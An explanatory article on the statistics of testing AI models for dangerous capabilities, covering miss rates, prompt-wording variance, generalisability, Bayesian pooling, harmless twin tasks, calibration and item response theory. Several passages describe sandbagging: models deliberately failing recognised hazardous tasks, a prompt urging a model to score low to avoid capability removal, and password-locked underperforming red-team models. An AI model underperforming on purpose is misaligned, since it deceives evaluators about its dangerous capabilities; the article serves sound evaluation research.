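Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the maximum at the centre of a mathematical model of testing. They place all dangers on one scale, *y*, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. A function *r*(*y*) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If a model has really reached level *y*ₜ, the probability that the tests fail to show that it has crossed a threshold *y*\* is:

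probability of a miss = exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. For a model at level 10, the integral is 2.5 and the probability of a miss is about 8%. If models advance by one level per period, then when the tests detect the crossing, they do so about 1.5 periods late on average. With four times the sensitivity, the average delay falls to half a period and the tests miss almost no crossings.

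Gaps in testing above the threshold increase the probability of a miss the most. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, perhaps because nobody has had time to build harder tests, that probability rises from 8% to about 40%. Even the more sensitive set of tests then misses about 10% of crossings. A developer that tests thoroughly up to its threshold, but not past it, has fewer chances to notice a missed crossing later.

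Adding wordings of a question can raise *r*(*y*), but fifty paraphrases will raise it less than fifty different tests would. If a model deliberately fails whenever it recognises the subject, all fifty paraphrases may miss the capability. Bova and colleagues name deliberate underperformance as one reason sensitivity may fall as models become more dangerous.

Their mathematical model leaves out false positives. It assumes that an AI model fails every test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high, and another test can only help. They made this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and they acknowledge that real tests produce false positives. The formula therefore shows how misses become rarer with more testing, but not when the extra tests start to flag too many harmless models. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has yet measured *r*(*y*) for a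 real set of tests.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The best balance depends on how common the capability is and how much each error costs. Let *π* be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability. Then:

expected cost = *π* × (1 − detection sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

In the worked example, using ten wordings instead of one raises detection sensitivity for the 60% model by about 89 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by about 13 points. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm when *π* is 10%, or about 15 times as bad when *π* is 1%.

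For the most dangerous capabilities, a miss could easily do more harm than that. A developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs, and if it publishes the weights, it can't take them back. AISI says that a key priority is to avoid underestimating risk-relevant capabilities. It also asks its researchers to prevent data leakage, in which information from the test items influences the choice of prompts or other settings. Fine-tuning experiments help to answer the separate question of how much effort to put into elicitation.

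False alarms also do harm. They make later warnings less credible, and they can delay a useful model and lead to safeguards that block legitimate virologists and security researchers. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing, because a developer under a tight deadline may dismiss a true warning as a false positive. If 1% of models had the capability and the tester used ten wordings without a retest, only about 6% of the flagged models would have it, so a developer would usually be right to doubt a flag. With a retest on 20 fresh items, about 81% of the flagged models would have the capability.

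A flag can justify temporary precautions before the retest is finished, much as OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra while it was still gathering evidence.

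## How much of the variation in scores comes from the prompt?

A tester needs to know how much of the variation in results comes from wording before deciding how many wordings to try. Ten paraphrases will add little if a model's failures depend mostly on which tasks are hard, and a hundred more tasks under the same prompt won't help if the failures depend mostly on phrasing. A small pilot can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation, called its variance component.

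### Splitting the variation between tasks and wordings

Suppose a model attempts four tasks under three wordings, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Task | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Task average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Score | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% overall |

The variance is the average squared distance of the twelve results from their mean of 0.5, which is 0.250. Write *Y*ᵢⱼ for the result on task *i* under wording *j*, *m*ᵢ for the average of task *i* and *m* for the overall average. The distance of any result from the overall average then has two pieces:

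*Y*ᵢⱼ − *m* = (*m*ᵢ − *m*) + (*Y*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus twice their product. Within a task, results above the task's average exactly balance results below it, so the products add up to zero. Averaging over all twelve results leaves:

total variance = average of (*m*ᵢ − *m*)² + average of (*Y*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢ)²

The item part comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Here it is (0.250 + 0.250 + 0.028 + 0.028) / 4 = 0.139. The wording part comes from results that change within a task. The variance within a task is 0 for tasks 1 and 2 and 0.222 for tasks 3 and 4, so the average over the four tasks is 0.111. Wording therefore accounts for 0.111 / 0.250, or 44%, of the variation.

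Wording can account for a large share of the variation without moving the score much. If three tasks had the outcomes 110, 101 and 011 under three wordings, all the variation would come from wording, yet every wording would score 67%. In the four-task example, only 0.042 of the 0.111 comes from some wordings being better than others overall. The other 0.069 comes from wordings that help on one task and not on another.

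The share due to wording also depends on which tasks are in the test. Without tasks 1 and 2, where wording made no difference, it would rise from 44% to 89% for the same model.

Romanou and colleagues found that prompt wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in scores for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The share was over half on MMLU and GPQA but smaller on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. They suggest that many models are now about equally competent on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. For GPQA, luck seems at least as good an explanation, because the questions are very hard and a model that is unsure of an answer may change it between runs even if the prompt stays the same.

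### Wording or chance?

With one run per task and wording, the variation attributed to wording also includes chance variation. If a model had a 50% chance of success on each task, whatever the wording, the calculation over many tasks and three wordings would attribute about two thirds of the variation to wording, when the true share is zero.

Separating the two requires repeated runs of the same prompt, which add a third term to the split:

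total variance = item part + wording part + run-to-run part

Two runs per prompt are enough for a rough estimate of the run-to-run part. If a model succeeds with probability *q*, the variance of one run is *q*(1 − *q*), and two runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The run-to-run part is therefore half the rate of disagreement. If repeated runs in the four-task example disagreed 20% of the time, the run-to-run part would be 0.10. With three wordings, about two thirds of that, or 0.067, would be included in the apparent wording part of 0.111. Wording itself would then account for only about 0.044, or 18% of the total instead of 44%. A real pilot would need far more than four tasks to estimate this reliably.

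Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their wording shares as upper bounds. They ran Claude at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. This reduces chance variation but may not eliminate it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy at temperature zero still had a standard deviation of up to nine points because of differences in computing infrastructure.

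The amount of chance variation depends on what the test measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variation in how original the models' ideas were, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. A tester who ran each prompt once and counted ideas could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the prompt.

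Repeated runs also make it easier to compare models. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more uncertainty to the comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval's 164 coding problems, two models that get about half the answers right must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

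Each repeated run must generate a new response, however. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that a caching service had returned stored copies for 99.8% of the supposedly repeated judgments. Without a check of the response identifiers, the judge models would have looked perfectly consistent.

### How far a score would hold under other prompts

Educational researchers faced a similar problem with essay exams, where a pupil's mark depends on the question and the examiner as well as the pupil's ability. They developed generalisability theory, which estimates how much a result would change with different questions or examiners. AI researchers now apply it to prompts, test items and judge models.

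For several models tested under the same prompts, the generalisability coefficient is:

*G* = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₚ/*p* + *V*ₑ/(*p* *r*))

*V*ₘ is the variance between the models' true averages over all acceptable prompts. *V*ₘₚ is the model-by-prompt variance, which is large when a prompt suits one model and not another. *V*ₑ is the residual variance, mostly chance. The tester runs each of *p* prompts *r* times. *G* is close to 1 when the differences between scores reflect lasting differences between the models, and close to 0 when other prompts or runs would produce an unrelated ranking.

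In this example, *V*ₘ = 0.010, *V*ₘₚ = 0.006 and *V*ₑ = 0.040. The models' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the chance error in a single run has a standard deviation of 20 points, about what a six-task test would produce. The last column below gives the standard error of a model's score relative to the other models.

| Design | Total runs per model | *G* | Error (points) |
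| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 prompt, run once | 1 | 0.18 | 21 |
| 1 prompt, run 100 times | 100 | 0.61 | 8 |
| 10 prompts, run once each | 10 | 0.68 | 7 |
| 10 prompts, run 10 times each | 100 | 0.91 | 3 |
| 100 prompts, run once each | 100 | 0.96 | 2 |

Running ten prompts once each gives more reliable scores than running one prompt 100 times. Repeating a prompt reduces chance error but not the model-by-prompt variance, so with one prompt *G* can't exceed 0.010 / 0.016, or about 0.63. Running 100 prompts once each gives the best result in the table, but that design can't separate the model-by-prompt variance from chance. It makes sense to repeat runs in a pilot to estimate the variance components, then use most of the runs in the main test for new prompts.

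*G* applies to comparisons between models. A prompt that makes the task harder for every model by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so the formula omits its effect. When a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold, that effect does matter, and the denominator needs another term, *V*ₚ/*p*, for differences in overall difficulty between prompts. If *V*ₚ were 0.005, the coefficient would drop from 0.61 to 0.47 for one prompt run 100 times, and from 0.91 to 0.87 for ten prompts run ten times each.

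Neither coefficient is the probability that a verdict is correct. A version with a built-in pass mark is easy to misread this way. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated it for a set of short science answers with perfectly accurate marks. Every pass or fail verdict was correct, but the coefficient was only 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the pass mark.

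The coefficient also depends on which models are tested. If *V*ₘ in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.010, because the models were all about equally capable, ten prompts run ten times each would give a coefficient of 0.50 instead of 0.91. The error in each model's score would still be 3 points. A developer testing one new model against a threshold should therefore look at the error in points rather than the coefficient.

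### Why more items don't fix a bad judge

Anand measured a similar ceiling for judge models, using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). The judges rated each response from 0 to 5. The questions came from well-known benchmarks of general helpfulness, not tests of dangerous capabilities.

If a judge rates one system more generously than other judges do, it will tend to do so on every question. With a single judge, adding questions therefore raises *G* only towards:

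ceiling = *V*ₛ / (*V*ₛ + *V*ₛⱼ)

*V*ₛ is the variance between systems, and *V*ₛⱼ is the variance from judges favouring different systems. The number of questions does not appear in the formula. The ceiling on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 for the six judges that were current models.

Adding a second judge can therefore improve reliability as much as adding many more questions. With MT-Bench's own grading instructions, two judges and 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75, the same as one judge and 77 questions. With only one judge, reliability could not reach 0.80 however many questions were used.

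How the judge gives its verdict matters even more. When judges compared two responses directly instead of rating each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986, and one judge was enough. But the response shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same response shown second, so the tester has to run each comparison in both orders. The tester also learns only which of two laboratory protocols is better, but may need to know whether either would work when testing for dangerous capability.

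### What the pilots found

Messing treats the prompt as one source of error, alongside test items, judges, temperature and repeated runs. The method estimates how much error each source contributes in a pilot, then predicts the error of any larger design, much as the table above does with invented numbers.

One pilot used AILuminate, a benchmark of safe behaviour. Three judge models assessed 141 responses under five versions of their instructions, eight times each. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

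Messing's figure seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that rewording a judge's instructions could move a model's harmful-response rate by 20 points, but it covers only effects that all the judges share. When a wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the effect falls under a separate component, which accounted for 12.4%. Zhang used a single judge, so both kinds of effect would have counted as wording. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and 94% of the responses in Messing's pilot were safe, most of them unambiguously.

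On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, Messing found that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Using the same family of statistical models on the same benchmark, Romanou and colleagues attributed more than half of the variance to wording. Their figure is higher because they measured variance in individual answers, while Messing measured variance in the average over 200 questions, where changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Messing also used only four ordinary prompts, without typos or padding, and accuracy under them ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.

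Messing also tried a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses were cut off before they reached an answer, and counting these as wrong would have raised the wording share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because it changed the answer format. That rule is sensible, but the result depends heavily on it. A tester who reports a wording share should also publish the prompts used to calculate it.

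Error bars that leave out variation from the prompt and the judge are too narrow, and a larger test makes this worse. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers and judge models can stand in for the people. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well, but with 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time instead of 95%. The extra data had narrowed the intervals around the result for that particular judge and prompt, and that result was slightly off.

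Scaffolds cause the same problem in tests of agents. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and scaffold, no pair was clearly separate.

### An interval from 0 to 0.879

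The best-known generalisability result for safety scores comes from Gringras's study of scaffolds, though it covers scaffolds and benchmarks rather than prompt wording. Gringras asked whether models would keep the same ranking by combined safety score if the tester had picked other scaffolds and benchmarks. The analysis covered five of the study's models, in all four set-ups and on all four benchmarks.

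The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. At the lower end, the combined score would give no lasting information about which model is safer, while at the upper end it would be reliable enough for many purposes. Because the data can't distinguish between these cases, the result doesn't prove that combined scores are useless, but nobody should base a release decision on this one.

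The interval is wide mainly because five models provide very little information about how much models differ in general. The estimate was also sensitive to which data were included. It rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and fell to zero when Gringras restored data that the main analysis had excluded.

The largest component, at about 59%, came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. Adding benchmarks should therefore help, but perhaps not enough. If the components are right, a study with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would reach only 0.51, even with six times as many combinations to test.

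Gringras also found that scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in individual responses, while benchmarks explained 15.1%. Even so, DeepSeek V3.2's score on the truthfulness benchmark differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations. A dangerous capability could similarly depend on the combination of model, task and configuration.

### Pooling sparse data with HiBayES

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have too few tasks for these calculations to be stable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) addresses this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which use results from the whole test to improve the estimate for each part. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach, which is designed for data that includes groups with fewer than 20 results. AISI's software of the same name applies these models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing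 framework.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values, called the prior, and updates it with the data. It gives a probability for every possible success rate instead of one best estimate. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that starts to worry when a model gets more than 25% of the answers right. It would be odd to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. Suppose a model solves 6 of 20 tasks, or 30%. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above 25% is 74%. The developer can then decide whether that is high enough to act on.

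"Hierarchical" means that the groups in the data have something in common. For results under several wordings, a simple version would be:

successes under wording *j* ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *L*(*η*ⱼ)), where *η*ⱼ ~ Normal(*μ*, *σ*)

The model makes *n*ⱼ attempts under wording *j*, and *L* is the logistic curve from the formula for *p*. Each wording has its own level of success, *η*ⱼ, and these levels cluster around a common average *μ* with spread *σ*. The software estimates all of them together. Luettgau and colleagues used this structure for subject areas, and they list prompts, scaffolds and sandbagging among the other sources of variation it can include.

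Because the wordings share an average, the analysis pulls an extreme result towards that average, and pulls harder when there is less data behind it. Statisticians call this partial pooling. On the percentage scale it works approximately like this:

estimate = *k* × (rate under this wording) + (1 − *k*) × (average rate), with *k* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation between wordings and *e* is the chance error in this wording's rate. Suppose the average rate is 40%, *s* is 10 points, and the model succeeds on 4 of 5 tasks under one wording. With only five tasks, the chance error is about 22 points, so *k* is 0.17 and the estimate is 47% rather than the observed 80%. If the model had succeeded on 80 of 100 tasks, *k* would be 0.81 and the estimate 72%.

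Pooling also keeps large groups of items from dominating the overall score. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions, all from ordinary benchmarks. It got 47% of the coding problems right and 84% of the reasoning questions. A plain average over all the items would be about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two scores, with a wide interval because they differed so much.

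*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared this approach with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the approach's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, the best-suited of the three. The paper's code is part of HiBayES, so this is not an independent test.

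Partial pooling can understate a hidden capability. In the earlier example, a model succeeds 60% of the time under one wording in ten and 5% under the rest. With 20 tries per wording, the approximate formula would pull the 60% down to about 45%. The formula assumes that wordings scatter evenly around an average, which is wrong for a model with one wording that unlocks a skill. More runs under that wording would correct the estimate, because the pull weakens as data accumulates. Testers should therefore use the pooled results to decide where to look next, and shouldn't dismiss an unusual result because pooling has shrunk it.

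The average *μ* describes the model under a typical prompt, because the effects of the wordings average out to zero here. It therefore differs from the capability *θ* in the formula for *p*, which described the model under the best possible phrasing, and it doesn't measure the most an attacker could get from the model.

### Which wording is right?

In the four-task example, the model scored 75% under wording A and 25% under wording B. Perhaps the model can do three of the tasks and wording B confused it, or it can do only one and wording A gave away part of the solution. Swapping the labels A and B doesn't change the total variance, the item part or the wording part, so the tester can't use them to tell which explanation is right. To find out, the tester has to read the prompts and transcripts or run another experiment.

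A bias that affects every wording equally doesn't appear in the wording part. Suppose a model could solve all four tasks but recognises three as cyberattacks and deliberately fails them, however the tester phrases them. Its results would be 111, 000, 000 and 000. The wording share would be zero, and the tests would look stable even though they missed three of the four tasks the model could solve. The same would happen if the scaffold lacked a necessary tool in every run.

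In a real example from Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge instead of the test-taker, marking 180 short science answers against checklists with the same instructions each time. A standard measure of reliability was 0.52 both for its marks and for perfectly accurate ones. Yet the judge had credited 10.4% of the points that the answers did not contain. Zhu found this error only by comparing the marks with the correct ones, because a judge and prompt that never change have no variance component of their own.

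Using several prompts and models helps only if their errors differ. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, using several prompting methods, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. The models agreed with one another more than with human experts. Combining their ratings worsened the match with pupils' learning, even when the models were unanimous.

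## Can a score be corrected with matched controls and calibration?

The four-task example did not show which wording gave the more accurate score. The tester can also give the model a matched control, which is a harmless task that needs the same skills, and check whether a change of wording changes both scores or only one.

### A harmless twin task

For a question about growing a dangerous virus, the twin could pose the same laboratory problem with a virus that infects only bacteria. Suppose a tester runs both kinds of task under three wordings:

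| Wording | Hazardous task | Harmless twin | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) | Hazardous ÷ twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 60% | 30 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| C | 10% | 79% | 69 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

Both scores rise by 20 points from A to B, so wording B probably helps the model with this sort of work in general. Under C, the twin's score stays almost where it was under B, while the hazardous task's score falls by 40 points. A harder or more confusing prompt should have lowered both scores, so the pattern suggests that the model refused or withheld answers, which lowers *a*, the probability of a real attempt. If the gap between the two scores had stayed at 30 points, the model would have scored 49% on the hazardous task under C. This corrected score implies that the model made a real attempt on only about a fifth of the tasks.

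The correction assumes that the model held nothing back under A and B. If the twins are as hard as the hazardous tasks, the 30-point gap may mean that the model is withholding under every wording, in which case its true score under B would be closer to 80%. The tester can check this with a helpful-only version of the model. If that version also scores 30 points lower on the hazardous tasks, the twins are easier. If it does equally well on both, the gap comes from withholding.

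Whether A and B differ also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a score *p*, the effects of capability, difficulty and wording add up, as they do inside the formula for *p*. From A to B, the log-odds rise by 0.85 on the hazardous task and by 0.98 on its twin. If the hazardous task had gained as much as the twin, its score would have reached 53% instead of 50%, so on this scale the model seems to withhold slightly more under B. By the ratio in the last column, it seems to withhold less under B, because the hazardous score rises from half of the twin's score to five eighths.

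Log-odds suit a wording that makes tasks easier or harder, and the ratio suits one that changes how often the model tries. A tester rarely knows in advance which a wording will do, so it is safest to trust only conclusions that hold on every scale, as the fall under C does. The difference between A and B is also too small to distinguish from sampling error, since the change in the gap has a standard error of about 9 points with 100 tasks of each kind. With 20 of each, even the 39-point jump in the gap from B to C is just over twice its standard error.

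### Problems with twins

Giving a model the same task twice, and changing only what it is told about the task, avoids the need to match two tasks for difficulty. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with harmless data-analysis questions. In the first condition, the model sees only the task. In the second, the prompt also states that the model has answered 10 questions correctly so far, that models with more than 10 correct answers will have their capability for sabotage removed, and that it must score low to remain in use. The second condition includes only questions the model answered correctly in the first, and leaves out runs with no answer, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

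This selection can produce false alarms. A model that solves each question 80% of the time, whatever the prompt, would fail about a fifth of the selected questions on the second attempt and appear to be sandbagging. A tester can measure this effect by repeating the plain condition on the selected questions.

A model could also defeat the comparison by doing badly on the twin. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained one model, Cedar, to underperform broadly and another, Oak, to underperform narrowly unless the prompt contained a password. The team expected Cedar to look less suspicious when investigators compared its scores across tasks. Honest models can look suspicious too. A small benign reference model scored 97% on noughts and crosses, so a larger model that played worse could seem to be hiding its skill.

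How the twin is scored also matters. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a test of safe behaviour, paired each of 1,235 harmful prompts with a benign one that used similar keywords. For 670 of the tasks, it also varied the language (English or Korean) separately from the setting (American or Korean institutions) to separate their effects. The models generally gave less harmful answers in Korean.

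That could reflect greater caution or weaker Korean. The benign prompts can't show which, because the researchers recorded only whether the model refused them, so a model that answered the benign Korean prompt badly would still pass. In a capability test, the benign twin has to be graded for correctness by the same standard as the hazardous task.

### Averaging and calibrating over prompts

When no good twin exists, a tester can average the score over several wordings or calibrate it, which means adjusting it to fit cases with known answers. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) compared these methods on image safety. Seven models that read images and text labeled each input as safe or unsafe under 15 wordings of the instructions. The study measured how well the models work as safety filters and did not test their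 dangerous capabilities.

The score was the probability that the model's first token was "unsafe" rather than "safe". For a typical input, its standard deviation across the 15 differently worded prompts was 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were also overconfident. Under a middling prompt, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

Weng and colleagues judged the scores mainly by log loss, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label. Averaging the probabilities from different prompts limits the loss from a confident mistake. For example, if a model gives the correct label 81% under one prompt and 1% under another, the losses are 0.21 and 4.61, with an average of 2.41. The averaged probability of 41% has a loss of only 0.89.

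To calibrate a score, the researchers fitted a curve to labelled examples from one benchmark, UnsafeBench. One of their options, Platt scaling, works like this:

calibrated score = *L*(*α* + *β* × log-odds of the original score)

The examples determine *α* and *β*. A *β* below 1 makes the scores less extreme. The researchers then applied the same curve to another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, without refitting it. The table gives the average loss over the seven models, where lower is better. The constant guess gives every input a 40.3% chance of being unsafe, which is the share of unsafe inputs in the UnsafeBench training data.

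| Method | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant guess | 0.666 | 0.685 |
| Average of 15 prompts | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One prompt, calibrated | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts, calibrated | 0.566 | 0.651 |

Plain averaging beat the constant guess for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench, but for only two of the seven on HoliSafe-Bench. It still beat the best single prompt, chosen in hindsight, on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging reduced the effect of wording, but the resulting probabilities were still wrong for the new data.

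Calibration did better. Calibrating one well-chosen prompt worked best for all seven models on the original benchmark, while the calibrated average worked best for six of the seven on the new one. Both methods raised more false alarms than intended on HoliSafe-Bench, where thresholds set to flag 5% of safe inputs in the training data flagged 17.4% of safe inputs with the calibrated average and 19.5% with the calibrated prompt.

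For a dangerous-capability verdict, the labelled examples would have to be models that testers already know to have or lack the capability. Few such models exist, and a new frontier model will differ from all of them, so testers should expect the same trouble with transfer.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, the source of *θ*, *b* and *g* in the formula for *p*, corrects for the difficulty of individual items. In its simplest version, the probability of success is *L*(*θ* − *b*), where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. Software estimates both from a table of which models solved which items. It raises a model's ability estimate if the model solves more items than predicted, raises an item's difficulty estimate if more models fail it than predicted, and repeats until the predictions fit the table. Two models that each solve 60%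 of their items can then get different ability estimates if one had harder items.

Richer versions add the guessing floor *g* and a discrimination parameter, which describes how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones.

The fitted model can also reveal improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while solving hard ones, even when the total score looks normal. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this check to look for sandbagging on HarmBench. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on all items or only on some, such as those in the category of harm where the model was weakest. The check caught at least 80% of the cases where the caution was selective, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

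When the model was cautious everywhere, its results showed no odd pattern, and it looked like a consistently safer model. To detect this, the tester needs an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. Broad underperformance like Cedar's would cause the same problem in a capability test, though the study measured refusals rather than skill.

### Finding the items that a wording changes

Variance components show how much wording matters overall, but not which questions it affects. To find those questions, testers can borrow a method from educational testing and check for differential item functioning. A question shows this if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at arithmetic as those who have.

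The groups here can be wordings instead of people. For item *j* under a new wording:

log-odds of success = *θ* − *b*ⱼ + *w* + *δ*ⱼ

The wording has an effect *w* on every item and an extra effect *δ*ⱼ on item *j*. The same model answers under both wordings, so *θ* stays fixed, which is an advantage over comparing groups of people. But the data don't determine *w* and the *δ* values separately, because raising *w* by 1 and lowering every *δ* by 1 leaves all predictions unchanged.

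Testers usually solve this by choosing anchor items, which they assume the wording affects only through *w*. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) uses a five-item example to show what happens when this assumption is wrong. To apply the example to wordings, suppose the new wording contains hints that make items 4 and 5 easier but do not affect the other three.

| Analysis | *w* | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
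| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True effects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Item 5 as the anchor | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both rows fit the answers equally well. With item 5 as the anchor, the wording seems to help in general but make the three unaffected items harder. A tester without a trusted anchor could choose the row with the smallest total of item effects, ignoring signs. This method works here (1.4 against 2.6) because most of the items didn't change. It would fail if a model withheld its answers on most of the test.

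Harmless twins are good anchors for a dangerous-capability test because there is no obvious reason for the model to withhold those answers. In the three-wording example, the twin's log-odds fall by 0.06 from B to C and the hazardous task's fall by 2.20, so *δ* for the hazardous task is about −2.1. The cause could be refusal, sandbagging or an unclear technical term that only the hazardous task uses, so the tester still has to read the transcripts.

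None of the studies described here has applied this method to rewordings of a hazard test. The closest large study, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), uses translations. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard ran about 100 models on two ordinary benchmarks: MGSM, a set of arithmetic word problems in 11 languages, and a version of MMLU in seven. They estimated the items' properties separately in each language and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

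Difficulty carried over best between languages, with agreement of 0.54 on MGSM, followed by guessing at 0.41 and discrimination at 0.18. The most discriminating questions in one language may therefore not be especially useful in another.

After allowing for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues found that 48.3% of the MGSM items tested and 31.8% of the MMLU items were significantly easier or harder in other languages than in English. Among the flagged items on both benchmarks, the chance of success shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. These results depend on the stability of the anchor items, which were the quarter whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages.

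The percentages are a poor guide to how many items a paraphrase would affect in a frontier model, because translation changes a question more than a paraphrase does and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

### Subtracting general ability

Another proposed correction removes whatever a test shares with general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued for checking this overlap because they worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They combined scores from a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one general-ability score, using the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This score captured about 70% of the variation between chat models. They then compared it with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks and found that about half of those benchmarks correlated closely with general ability.

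Newer work finds the same overlap. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single factor explained 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with each other. For instance, scores on a refusal test had a correlation of 0.50 with scores on questions from the American law school entrance exam.

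Adjusting for ability can make sense when measuring safe behaviour. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ranked models on agent-safety tests and on a combination of MMLU and GPQA. They predicted each model's safety rank from its knowledge rank and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. They adjusted the ranks for success on customer-service tasks in the same way. After these adjustments, none of the three safety scores they checked was significantly related to task success. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. The adjustment also accounts only for the knowledge that MMLU and GPQA measure, not for skill with tools.

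For dangerous capabilities, the adjustment can remove what the test is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues included WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and inverted its scores so that higher meant safer. These scores had correlations with general ability of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. More capable models know more that could help an attacker, and general ability accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the biology rankings.

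Suppose a strong model is 2 standard deviations above average in general ability and 1.75 above average in hazardous biology. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.875, the model's expected biology score is 0.875 × 2 = 1.75, so its adjusted score, the actual score minus the expected one, is zero. A weak model is 1 standard deviation below average in ability and 0.5 below in biology. Its expected score is −0.875, so its adjusted score is +0.375. The adjustment ranks the weak model as more dangerous, although an attacker would learn much more from the strong one.

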